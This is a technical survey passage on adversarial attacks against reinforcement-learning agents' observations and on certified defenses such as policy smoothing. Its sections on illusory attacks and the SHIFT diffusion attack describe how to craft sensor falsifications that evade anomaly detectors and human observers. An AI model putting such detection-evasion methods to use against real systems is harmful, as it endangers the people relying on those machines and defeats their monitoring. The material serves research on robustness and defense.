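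It also assumes that $\bar\epsilon$ matches the speed of the real disturbance, and the right value depends on how often the robot reads its sensors. Suppose the tilt error can change by at most 2 radians per second. At a hundred readings a second, the coupling limit is 0.02 radians per step, and a full swing takes a tenth of a second. At ten readings a second, the same error can change by 0.2 radians between readings. That is $2\epsilon$, so the limit has no effect and the coupled attacker is the same as the independent one. A designer therefore has to compare how often two robots read their sensors before using the same $\bar\epsilon$ for both.

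A human attacker who writes false numbers straight into the data stream isn't limited by physical inertia, so they would respect a coupling limit only by choice, most plausibly to avoid detection. The 2021 paper on real-time attacks requires its attacker to evade detection, but does this by keeping each perturbation small, which is the reasoning behind the per-step bound. A coupling limit further helps the attacker evade detection if the defender watches for sudden jumps. But the defender sees only the readings, so a jump in the error reveals the attack only if it looks different from the robot's own movement.

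### The argument from a smaller search

The other reason is that the limit may make the attacker easier to train. Liang and colleagues argue that a smaller space of perturbations helps the attacker find the best attack, provided that the space contains it. With $\bar\epsilon = \epsilon/5$, the attacker at each step chooses from an interval at most a fifth as wide as the per-step bound alone allows. Over ten tilt readings, this leaves less than one part in 1.9 million of the error sequences that the per-step bound permits. The reduction is much larger for observations with more numbers. On Hopper, if both limits apply to each of the 11 coordinates separately, the coupled attacker has at most one part in 49 million of the independent attacker's options at a single step.

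That condition is a large assumption. It holds for the slow cart, where the worst error is constant, but not for the fast cart, where the worst error reverses at once. The argument also assumes that attackers trained without the coupling limit fail to find the best attack.

Liang and colleagues have some evidence for this second assumption. They trained attackers with different coupling limits against a WocaR agent and found that the attack did the most damage at $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$. The agent's return was higher at larger values, so unless the difference is due to chance, the attackers with looser limits must have missed stronger attacks that were available to them. The attacks also became weaker when the limit was close to zero, as expected if such a tight limit ruled out attacks that the attacker needed.

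The search probably gets easier by less than the counts above suggest. Liang and colleagues attacked observations with PA-AD, in which a director chooses a direction for the agent's action and an actor searches for an observation that pushes the action that way. On Hopper, an action has only three numbers. The coupling limit shrinks the space the actor searches but leaves the director with as many directions as before, although fewer of them may have much effect.

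The two arguments also lead to different ways of choosing $\bar\epsilon$. For realism, one can measure how fast the disturbance changes and use that rate, whereas finding a strong attacker means trying several values and keeping the one that does the most harm. Liang and colleagues took the second approach. They chose the value from the results of training the attacker and advise setting the limit so that it strengthens the attack. Their limit of $\epsilon/5$ is therefore a good setting for finding weaknesses in simulated robots, but it isn't an estimate of how fast any real sensor's errors change.

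### Coupling to the last ten steps

The basic definition compares each perturbation only with the previous one. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues also try an attacker with a longer memory, applying the coupling limit to the mean of the last ten perturbations. Their description of this version is ambiguous and could mean either of two rules.

On one reading, each new perturbation must lie within $\bar\epsilon$ of the mean of the previous ten:

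$$\Bigl\lVert p_t - \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} p_{t-k} \Bigr\rVert \le \bar\epsilon.$$

This makes reversals much slower. If the tilt error has been +0.1 for ten steps, the attacker must lower the mean gradually, and with $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$ the error takes about 50 steps to reach −0.1. Small reversals remain possible. If the last ten errors alternated between +0.02 and −0.02, the attacker can keep alternating because the mean stays at zero.

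On the other reading, the mean itself may move by at most $\bar\epsilon$ per step. Each step replaces one of the ten perturbations in the window, so the mean changes by a tenth of the difference between the old perturbation and the new one. That difference is at most $2\epsilon$, so the mean never moves by more than $\epsilon/5$. With the usual setting of $\bar\epsilon = \epsilon/5$, this rule would exclude nothing, and the attacker could choose each perturbation independently. Only the first reading makes sense as a coupled attack at that setting.

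Expanding the state makes this attacker memoryless too, but the state has to include all ten perturbations because the attacker can't tell from the mean alone which value will drop out next. On Hopper, this adds 110 numbers to the true state.

### A limit that grows during the attack

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, let the coupling limit change over time. They work on constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the cost of entering a hazardous area, below a threshold. Their limit at each step is

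$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad \lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert \le \bar\epsilon_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The per-step bound $\epsilon$ still applies. Writing out the recursion gives

$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_0 + \alpha \bigl( \lVert p_0 \rVert + \lVert p_1 \rVert + \dots + \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert \bigr),$$

so the limit depends on the total distortion so far. It can never shrink, and it grows fastest when the attacker uses the largest errors.

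The growing limit eventually reaches $2\epsilon$, after which the attacker can choose each perturbation independently of the previous one. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ (the value Liang and colleagues used on Walker), a starting limit of 0.01, and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit grows by 0.005 per step if every perturbation has full size. It then takes 18 steps to grow from 0.01 to 0.1.

The attacker loses nothing by waiting. It can hold the error at +0.05 for all 18 steps, which uses none of its permitted change, and then switch to −0.05 in a single step. When the starting limit is $\epsilon/5$, the limit reaches $2\epsilon$ after $1.8/\alpha$ steps, whatever the size of $\epsilon$. To keep the limit below $2\epsilon$ throughout a 1000-step episode against this attacker, $\alpha$ would have to be less than 0.0018.

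Xu and colleagues let the limit grow so that attackers can explore stronger attacks over time, and they describe two such attacks. In one, an attacker shines a laser at a car's camera and slowly raises the intensity until the car mistakes the glare for a lane marking and steers into oncoming traffic. In the other, an attacker hijacks a warehouse robot's positioning signal and adds a growing offset in a fixed direction until the robot drives into an area with hazardous materials.

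In both examples, the error grows in size but keeps the same direction. The formula instead increases how fast the error may change, while its size stays below $\epsilon$. A fixed coupling limit already permits an error that grows in one direction. With $\bar\epsilon = 0.01$, the error can grow steadily from zero to its full size of 0.05 in five steps or in five hundred. The growing limit also permits sudden reversals, which neither example involves and which Xu and colleagues say their method prevents.

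## The case for bounding the whole episode

Neither the per-step bound nor the coupling limit restricts how much distortion an attacker can accumulate over an episode. Some researchers therefore limit the sequence of perturbations as a whole, either by capping their total size or by requiring the false observations, taken together, to look like those of an ordinary episode.

### A total budget

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker divide its distortion among the steps however it likes, as long as

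$$\sqrt{\lVert p_0 \rVert_2^2 + \lVert p_1 \rVert_2^2 + \dots + \lVert p_{T-1} \rVert_2^2} \;\le\; B.$$

With a budget of $B = 0.5$, an attacker could make one tilt reading wrong by 0.5 radians, hold an error of 0.1 for 25 steps, or hold an error of 0.01 for 2,500 steps. The attacker may base each perturbation on everything that has happened so far, so it can save its budget for the moments that matter. In Pong, these are when the ball is close to the agent's paddle, because a wrong move while the ball is flying away does little harm.

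The same observation led Kumar and colleagues to certify the total reward directly, while allowing individual actions to change. Earlier certificates showed that the agent's action at a given step could not change under attack. If that guarantee fails at even one step of an episode, the certificate gives no useful bound on the total reward.

### Policy smoothing

Their defense, policy smoothing, adds random noise to every observation before the agent's network processes it:

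$$\bar\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s_t + \delta_t), \qquad \delta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each number in the observation gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The method works with any network and needs no knowledge of the environment.

Cohen and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers in 2019. Their proof compares two round clouds of noisy images, one centred on the true image and one on the distorted image. The more the clouds overlap, the less the attacker can change the classifier's output. In reinforcement learning the attacked cloud may not be round, because the agent's first action may reveal something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can use that information to choose its second perturbation.

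Kumar and colleagues solve this with an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart. If an event, such as the robot still standing at the end of the episode, has probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, the proof gives the lowest probability it could have under attack.

1. An attacker may choose its perturbations at random. Some fixed choice of the random outcomes does at least as much harm as the average over them, so it is enough to consider deterministic attackers.
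2. For a given attacker, the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the worst possible event. It consists of the episodes whose probability the attack reduces most, relative to their probability without an attack. The environment's own probabilities cancel in this ratio, which is why the method doesn't need to know them.
3. If the attacker has budget left at the end, it can enlarge its last perturbation until the budget is gone. This can only make the worst event less likely.
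4. Now fix everything that happened before step $j$, and suppose the attacker perturbs only steps $j$ and $j+1$ from then on. The noise at these steps is equally spread in all directions, so only the combined length of the two perturbations matters, $\sqrt{\lVert p_j \rVert^2 + \lVert p_{j+1} \rVert^2}$. A single perturbation of that length at step $j$, along the first coordinate, gives the same worst-case probability.
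5. Repeating this merger from the end of the episode to its beginning leaves an attacker that spends all of $B$ on the first coordinate of the first perturbation.

What remains is a one-dimensional problem, a bell curve of width $\sigma$ shifted by $B$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

$$\Pr(\text{event under attack}) \;\ge\; \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\bigr).$$

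The last step of the proof uses an attacker who falsifies one number in the first reading, which would hardly disturb most robots. But in some environments this is the most damaging attack. Kumar and colleagues construct one, a single-step game in which the agent earns its reward only if the first number it sees is below a cutoff. The bound is exact for that game, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the environment.

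Suppose the balancing robot adds noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ radians to its tilt reading and still stays up for all 200 steps in 99% of episodes. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$, an attacker with $B = 0.1$ cannot reduce this below $\Phi(1.33)$, or 90.8%. With an undiscounted reward of 1 per step, the expected return is then at least 181 out of 200. In practice the 99% must be estimated from samples. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate and subtracted a margin for sampling error, so their bounds hold with 95% confidence.

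The guarantee covers attackers with memory, agents with memory, and partially observable environments. Recurrent agents therefore pose no special difficulty, although they did for guarantees proved only against memoryless attackers.

### From a per-step bound to a budget

Suppose each observation contains $d$ numbers and none of them may be off by more than $\epsilon$. Over $T$ steps, the attacker can then use a total of at most

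$$B = \epsilon \sqrt{dT}.$$

A smoothing certificate for this $B$ also covers every attack that obeys the per-step bound, including coupled attacks. The coupling limit doesn't reduce the budget required, because a coupled attacker can hold every error at $\epsilon$ for the whole episode.

Because of the $\sqrt{T}$ factor, the certificate quickly becomes useless as episodes get longer. The table shows this for a success rate of 99% without an attack, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and each tilt reading off by at most 0.01 radians, a tenth of the usual bound.

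| Steps in the episode | Equivalent budget $B$ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 98.7% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90.8% |
| 400 | 0.20 | 62.8% |
| 1000 | 0.32 | 20.2% |
| 2500 | 0.50 | 0.4% |

At the usual bound of 0.1 radians, an episode of 200 steps needs a budget of 1.41, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. To keep that rate at 50%, the robot would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 35 degrees and still succeed 99% of the time when not attacked.

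The numbers are worse for images. The Atari agents of Kumar and colleagues take 84 × 84 pixel images as input. If every pixel may be off by one brightness level for 100 steps, the budget is 3.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A 50% guarantee would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is more than the difference between black and white.

### What the certificates achieve

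Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and playing the Atari games Pong and Freeway. The agents act on several recent frames at a time. The attacker may distort each frame only when it first appears, but the distortion remains as long as the agent uses that frame.

They plot the certified returns as curves against $B$. On the pole-balancing task and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the average return guaranteed to a smoothed agent against any attacker was higher than the return an undefended agent kept under attack. This is a strong result because it compares a guarantee for one agent with a measurement for the other. When they attacked the smoothed agents, returns stayed well above the certified level, so they could not tell whether the certificate was too pessimistic or their attack too weak.

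The method failed on a full game of Pong, in which play continues until one side has 21 points. The certificate has to allow for an environment in which one early perturbation ruins every later reward. But in Pong, one round has little effect on the next, so an attacker has to use some of its budget in every round to lower the average score. The budget it needs grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise the agent can tolerate doesn't.

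Noise also lowers performance when there is no attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses smoothing to certify individual actions, rather than the return, for agents that must reach their goals without colliding. With $\sigma = 0.10$, smoothing reduced the attack-free success rate to about 65% for all the policies tested. The paper therefore recommends deploying the policies without smoothing, which means the certificate doesn't apply to the deployed policy, and treats the certificate as a check on how smooth the policies are.

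### Later certificates

Policy smoothing certifies the probability that the return exceeds a given threshold, and combines many thresholds into a bound on the average. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average directly. An attack changes the probability distribution over episodes, and the budget limits how far the attack can move that distribution. ReCePS uses convex optimization to find the lowest average return among all distributions within that distance of the unattacked one, including some that no attack could produce.

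Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than policy smoothing for the same budget, especially on Freeway, though the difference is smaller when the noise is large. This is surprising, because the one-step game can be extended to make policy smoothing's bound exact at every threshold at once. If both methods are correct, ReCePS can only certify higher returns by losing less when it estimates the bound from a limited number of episodes. The paper also covers budgets on the sum of the unsquared errors. Its formula for this case gives a nonzero distance even when there is no attack, which looks like a misprint.

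*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) certifies percentiles of the return instead of its average. For an attacker with $B = \sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without an attack, since $\Phi(0 - 1) = 0.16$. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) changes how agents are trained so that they stay certified against larger perturbations. Its bound on the expected return still relies on the adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma.

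The most recent extension, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, builds on ReCePS but certifies a quantity that penalises unpredictable returns:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[G], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

An agent that usually scores 200 but sometimes falls immediately gets a lower value than a steady agent with the same average. Training agents to be risk-averse generally raised their certified bounds, even when the certified quantity was the ordinary average. The increase was clearest for large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again because the policies became overcautious.

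### A budget compared with a coupling limit

Two carts from the earlier examples show how the limits differ. The fast cart loses its tall load if it shifts by more than 0.15 metres in a step. The other cart corrects only a tenth of its apparent distance from the line at each step.

| Attack | Cart with the tall load | Cart that corrects a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled: errors up to 0.1 m, changing by at most 0.02 m per step | Keeps its load | Ends up 10 cm from the line |
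| Total budget of 0.11 m | Loses its load on the second step | Never more than 2.5 cm from the line |

An error of +0.077 metres followed by one of −0.077 metres has a total size of 0.109 metres (L2 norm) and topples the load. The coupling limit forbids this reversal but allows the constant error that pushes the other cart off its line. The budget would allow only one full-sized error before the attacker used it up.

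A total budget is a reasonable model of an attacker who can interfere only briefly, for example by jamming a signal during a few critical seconds, but a poor model of a miscalibrated gyroscope, whose readings are always wrong.

### Passing every bound and still looking wrong

The size of each error does not reliably show whether a defender will notice the attack. Suppose the cart with the tall load is exactly on its line and the attacker makes the sensor show +0.1 metres. The cart moves back 0.1 metres, so a defender who knows how it moves can predict that the next reading will be 0. The cart is actually at −0.1, and the attacker adds an error of −0.1, so the sensor shows −0.2. Neither error exceeds the bound of 0.1, but the reading is 0.2 metres from the prediction.

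For this cart, the gap between the predicted and the actual reading is always $p_{t+1} - p_t$. A coupling limit of 0.02 also caps the gap at 0.02. An attack with a constant error leaves no gap after the first reading.

This works only because the cart moves the same way wherever it is, whereas the balancing robot's motion depends on how far it leans. If the robot stands upright with its wheels idle while the sensor shows a steady lean of 0.1 radians, the error never changes, so the attack satisfies any coupling limit. But a robot that really leaned that far with idle wheels would be falling, so the steady reading reveals the attack.

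### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, make detectability itself the limit. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of everything the agent sees and does in an episode without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under an attacker $\nu$. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \kappa.$$

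The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The threshold $\kappa$ therefore limits how well any detector can perform, even one that records the whole episode. At $\kappa = 0$ the best possible detector can only guess, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a *perfect* illusory attack. The definition does not limit the size of an error.

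They illustrate it with a game that lasts one step. The game starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. The reward depends on both the state and the action. Without an attack, the agent's expected return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 twice as often as state 2, the reverse of the true frequencies. To stay hidden, a perfect illusory attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half of the time in state 2. The agent then sees state 1 in a third of the games, as it would without an attack, and its expected return is 1/6 instead of 0.

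In longer tasks, a perfect illusory attack replaces the real world with a simulated one. If the robot starts with a lean of 0.04 radians to the right, the attacker shows the agent a lean of 0.04 radians to the left, which is just as common at the start. From then on, the attacker ignores the real robot and shows the agent how a simulated robot leaning left would respond to the agent's actions, so the agent balances the simulated robot while the real one falls over.

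Such a deception is hard to keep small. For small leans, the robot's next state is roughly a linear function of its state and action, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + b\,a_t$. The imaginary robot follows the same rule with the same actions, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$p_{t+1} = A\,p_t.$$

The error grows in the same way as the lean of a robot that nobody is balancing. For a pendulum one metre long, with a hundred readings a second, a growing lean increases by about 3% between readings. At this rate, an error of 0.01 radians passes 0.1 after about three quarters of a second. A perfectly consistent attack on an unstable machine therefore tends to exceed the per-step bound early in the episode, and so no longer meets the definition of a coupled attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues allowed errors of up to 1 for their perfect attacks, on a scale where 1 is the largest observation, and errors of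 0.05 or 0.2 for their other attacks.

In an environment where the readings often jump anyway, an illusory attacker has more options, including sudden changes in the error it adds that a coupling limit would forbid.

### Tests with a detector

Franzmeyer and colleagues first measured how much robust training helps against per-step attacks. At a bound of 0.05, policy smoothing improved the agents' performance under attack by 61% on average, while ATLA improved it by 10%. At 0.2, the improvements were only 15% and 8%. They concluded that a defender facing large errors has to detect the attack and respond to it, for instance by shutting the system down.

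The agents had a detector trained on unattacked episodes and tuned to raise a false alarm on about 3% of such episodes. The table shows the agent's average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged. The per-step bound is 0.2 for every attack except the perfect attack, where it is 1. The unrestricted attack is learned and has no detectability limit.

| Task | No attack | Unrestricted attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
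|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 (3.1%) | −1644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The unrestricted attack did the most damage on every task, but the detector caught it nearly every time. The learned illusory attack almost always evaded detection but did less damage, with a very small difference on CartPole and a larger one on HalfCheetah.

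These results show that the attack can evade one detector, and the attacker had an advantage because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the attack's threshold to that detector's sensitivity. Estimating the divergence over whole episodes is also hard, so in training they penalised a simpler quantity, the distance between each false observation and the one that the simulator predicts from the previous false observation. The learned attacks still seem detectable in principle. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of ordinary episodes and none of the attacked ones. Over the thousand or so episodes they ran, it would be expected to flag about thirty if nothing had changed, so the absence of any flags would be a clear sign that something had.

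### Tests with people

Ten graduate-level students watched short videos of the pendulum and the pole-balancing cart, and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video without an attack. They flagged 81% of the videos with the unrestricted attack and 83% of those with another norm-bounded attack. They flagged 32% of those with illusory attacks and 34% of those with no attack.

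Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the participants could not tell illusory attacks from normal behavior. With ten people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The clips were also very short, at 100 frames for the pendulum and 10 for the cart. An operator who watches a machine all day would see much more of its behavior.

For defense, they recommend better anomaly detectors and policies that use them, but they doubt that software will be enough. If the false observations have exactly the right distribution, no analysis of them can reveal the attack. They therefore also call for protecting the sensors and the channels that carry their readings. A second sensor that the attacker can't reach would also expose the attack, since the imaginary robot and the real one soon lean in different directions.

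### Consistency with history

Franzmeyer and colleagues worked with observations of at most 17 numbers. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to camera images with an attack called SHIFT. They argue that norm-bounded attacks on images rarely change what an image shows. In a driving simulator, an attack that could alter every pixel by up to 15 of 255 brightness levels added visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were. They argue that recent defenses succeed because such noise is easy to remove.

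SHIFT drops the norm bound. A false image counts as *realistic* if it is close to some image that the environment could produce, and as *history-aligned* if the state it shows could follow from the last few images that the agent saw:

$$\Pr\bigl(S_t \text{ matches } \tilde s_t \mid \text{last } k \text{ observations}\bigr) > 0.$$

The requirement is weaker than the one for a perfect illusory attack, because the false image only has to be possible and doesn't have to appear as often as it normally would. In the two-state game, always showing the wrong state would meet the requirement, although anyone who counted the states over many games would notice.

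SHIFT produces the images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Sun and colleagues train it on ordinary episodes to generate the next image from the recent ones, then steer it toward images that lead the agent to choose bad actions. One version, SHIFT-O, follows the real history and changes a detail, such as removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, follows the false history, so the driver sees a car that has already passed the crossing while the real car is still approaching it.

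Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT lowered returns by more than 50% in various environments and broke every defense they tested, including those that use diffusion models to reconstruct the true image. They could not check the definitions exactly, because nobody can list all the images an environment might produce. They used approximate measures of realism and consistency instead.

They also define a stricter condition, *trajectory faithfulness*, for agents that have some independent knowledge of the true state. It caps the total distance between false and true images over the last $k$ steps, which makes it a budget over a moving window. SHIFT-O stays closer to the truth than SHIFT-I by this standard because it leaves most of the scene unchanged.

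Sun and colleagues criticise the coupling limit of Liang and colleagues for comparing only two consecutive steps and still relying on a norm. Removing a pedestrian changes many pixels by a large amount at once, so a tight coupling limit would rule it out in the middle of an episode. With a large enough per-step bound, the same limit would let an attacker fade the pedestrian out over a hundred frames, which no real street scene would show.

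## The case for giving the attacker and the agent memory

Much of the theory behind the per-step bound treats both the attacker and the agent as memoryless. But an attacker can easily keep a record of the episode, and so can an agent with a recurrent network. Some researchers therefore let both use everything they have seen and done. The effect depends on which of them gains more from memory, and in one common case the attacker gains nothing.

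### When an attacker gains from memory

Suppose the agent is fixed and memoryless, and the attacker has only a per-step bound. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the solution of the attacker's Bellman equation, which is the agent's return from state $s$ under the best memoryless attacker. Let $\nu$ be any attacker with the same bound and any amount of memory, and let $V_\nu(h)$ be the agent's expected return under $\nu$ after a history $h$ that ends in state $s$. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $V_\nu(h) - \tilde V(s)$ over all histories. If $m$ were negative, memory would help the attacker after at least one history.

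Let $h'$ be the history one step later and $s'$ the state it ends in. Then

$$V_\nu(h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R + \gamma V_\nu(h')\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[R + \gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr] + \gamma m \;\ge\; \tilde V(s) + \gamma m.$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of $m$. The second holds because $\tilde V(s)$ is the minimum of the same expectation over every reading in $B(s)$, including whichever one $\nu$ chose. Subtracting $\tilde V(s)$ gives $m \ge \gamma m$, and since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $m$ can't be negative. An attacker who always shows the reading that attains the minimum leaves the agent exactly $\tilde V(s)$, so some memoryless attack is optimal. (If every episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the attacker also needs a clock, because there is no point in starting a fall that takes ten steps when only five remain.)

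Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker facing a frozen agent is solving an ordinary MDP. Such an MDP always has an optimal memoryless policy, so their result leads to the same conclusion.

The proof assumes that the agent's response to a reading doesn't depend on earlier readings. Suppose instead that the balancing robot estimates how fast it is tipping by subtracting the previous tilt reading from the current one. While the robot stands still, its true state is constant, so a deterministic memoryless attacker adds the same error every time and the subtraction removes it. If a memoryless attacker instead chooses an error of +0.1 or −0.1 radians with equal probability at each step, the estimated change is wrong by 0.2 radians half of the time. An attacker that remembers its last error can alternate between the two values, making the estimate wrong by 0.2 radians every time.

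The proof also assumes that $B(s)$ doesn't depend on earlier perturbations, so it doesn't directly cover a coupled attacker or one with a total budget. Either attacker can become memoryless again if the state is extended to include the last perturbation for the coupled attacker, or the remaining budget for the one with a total budget.

### An attack that uses its own past perturbations

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests how much memory helps an attacker in practice. Its attacker is a transformer, a network that processes sequences, and it chooses each perturbation based on the states, actions and perturbations so far. The only hard limit is a bound on the L2 norm of the perturbation at each step. The paper reports that this attack improves on earlier learned attacks by about 3%, and argues that attacks such as PA-AD fall short because they ignore history.

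The table gives the average scores of agents trained with four standard algorithms to play the Atari game Breakout. A lower score means a stronger attack. "Earlier" is the strongest of four earlier learned attacks in each case.

| Agent | No attack | Attacker knows the agent: earlier | Attacker knows the agent: transformer | Agent unknown: earlier | Agent unknown: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
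| DQN | 356 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 40.6 | 28.3 |
| A3C | 385 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| TRPO | 416 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| PPO | 427 | 34.3 | 6.9 | 48.2 | 20.2 |

When the attacker knows the agent, the transformer's lead over earlier attacks ranges from nothing to about 6% of the unattacked score. If these agents are memoryless and the attacker sees the full state, memory itself can't explain any of that lead. The earlier methods must then have missed memoryless attacks as strong as the transformer's.

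History can still help an attacker who lacks some of the information the proof assumes. A single frame of Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction, so an attacker that sees one frame at a time needs the previous frames to work out the true state. An attacker who doesn't know which agent it faces can also learn about the agent from its responses. The transformer's lead is more consistent when the agent is unknown, as one would expect if it were learning this way. The paper's explanation is instead that its method of estimating a perturbation's value is less easily misled when the attacker has to practise on a substitute agent.

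Other results in the paper suggest that the attacker's training matters a lot. In the game Seaquest, a DQN agent scored 2385 without an attack. It scored 360 against a transformer trained on recordings of strong attacks, but 2326 against one with the same kind of memory trained on recordings of random attacks. Longer histories improved the attack up to a point, but the versions compared in the main text all keep some history, so they don't show how the network would perform without any. A cleaner test would compare the attack with and without history against agents known to be memoryless, where any gain has to come from better search.

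The paper also reports that, in a football simulator, simpler attacks made the player with the ball lose control of it, while the transformer tended to make the player pass to an opponent. This doesn't show that the attacker needed memory, because a memoryless attacker can also plan over several steps, as the transformer seems to have done.

In Pong, the paper tested the transformer attack on agents with three kinds of defense, using four training algorithms for each. The transformer did the most damage in eight of the twelve cases, and an earlier learned attack did more in the other four.

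### Agents that remember

The case for memory is stronger for the agent than for the attacker, because the agent never sees the true state. If the tilt sensor shows a lean of 0.06 radians to the left, the robot may really be leaning 0.04 to the right or 0.16 to the left. The agent's earlier readings and actions help it judge which is more likely.

Zhang and colleagues' ATLA paper proves that an agent facing a fixed memoryless attacker is solving a partially observable MDP. The attacker acts like a noisy sensor, with a rule $\nu(\tilde s \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each reading $\tilde s$ in each true state $s$. The best policy for such a problem typically depends on history.

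A small grid world demonstrates this. The agent has to reach a target and avoid traps, and the attacker can show the agent any cell next to its true position. The policy that is optimal without an attack repeatedly runs into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states, found by a standard solver for partially observable problems, gets a near-perfect score against the same attacker. The example has no neural network, so the failure comes from the policy itself, and a smoother network wouldn't fix it. But the solver was given the exact attacker the agent would face. The example doesn't show how well the eight-state policy would do against a new attacker that adapts to it.

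For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an LSTM, a recurrent network, and trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps. The table compares agents with and without the LSTM by their lowest average return under any of the six types of attack.

| Task | Standard training, no memory | Standard training, LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1224 |
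| Walker | 1086 | 1259 | 2213 | 3219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2170 | 2485 |

With ATLA, the LSTM agent did better on all four tasks, most clearly on Walker, though the difference on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes. Without robust training, memory helped a little on three tasks and hurt on the fourth, and none of these agents was robust. Training without an attacker doesn't teach an agent what an attacked sequence of readings looks like.

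Memory alone was also far from enough on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers. Adding the smoothness penalty raised the LSTM agent's return from 716 to 3765. On Walker, the penalty made almost no difference, with returns of 3219 and 3239.

The proof about memoryless attackers raises a doubt about these comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for their learned attack, the attacker receives only the true state. That is enough against an agent without memory but may not be against an LSTM agent. If the attackers in these tests had no memory, some of the LSTM agents' apparent gain in robustness may come from weaker attacks.

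### No policy is best from every starting state

Zhang and colleagues showed that no memoryless policy is best from every state in their three-state example. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* proves that memory doesn't help in the same example.

In that example, always taking the first action is worth 100, the highest possible value, from states 2 and 3, but 0 from state 1. Tossing a coin is worth 50 from every state. A policy that is best from every state would therefore have to be worth 100 from states 2 and 3 and at least 50 from state 1, which the proof shows is impossible.

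1. Suppose such a policy exists, the game starts in state 1, and the attacker always tells the truth. To earn anything, the agent must try the second action at some point. Let $n$ be the first step at which it might do so. Until then it has seen state 1 at every step and taken the first action every time.
2. Now start the game in state 3, and let the attacker show state 1 at every step. The agent sees exactly what it saw before, so it takes the first action until step $n$, which keeps it in state 3.
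3. At step $n$ the agent may again try the second action, which earns nothing in state 3. Its expected return is then below 100, so the policy isn't best from state 3 after all.

Memory is useless here because the attacker can make the two histories identical. The agent has to choose which starting state to favor, and the best choice depends on how likely each one is. If the game starts in state 1 10% of the time, always taking the first action is worth 90 on average, against 50 for tossing a coin. If it starts there 90% of the time, always taking the first action is worth only 10.

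The difficulty disappears once the designer fixes the starting probabilities. The paper proves that a finite game then has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The agent's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that maximize its return against the worst-case attacker. In both results, the players may use their full histories.

### Turning the problem into a game that a solver can handle

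To compute an equilibrium, the paper converts the SA-MDP into a *one-sided partially observable stochastic game*, in which one player sees the true state and the other sees only observations. Karel Horák and colleagues had published a solver for such games in 2023. Their solver expects both players to move at the same time, whereas in an SA-MDP the attacker moves first and the agent responds to the reading. The conversion splits each step in two:

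1. The attacker chooses a reading from $B(s)$, while the agent has only a dummy action available. The agent then receives the reading.
2. The agent chooses its real action, while the attacker has only a dummy action. The environment pays the reward and moves to the next state.

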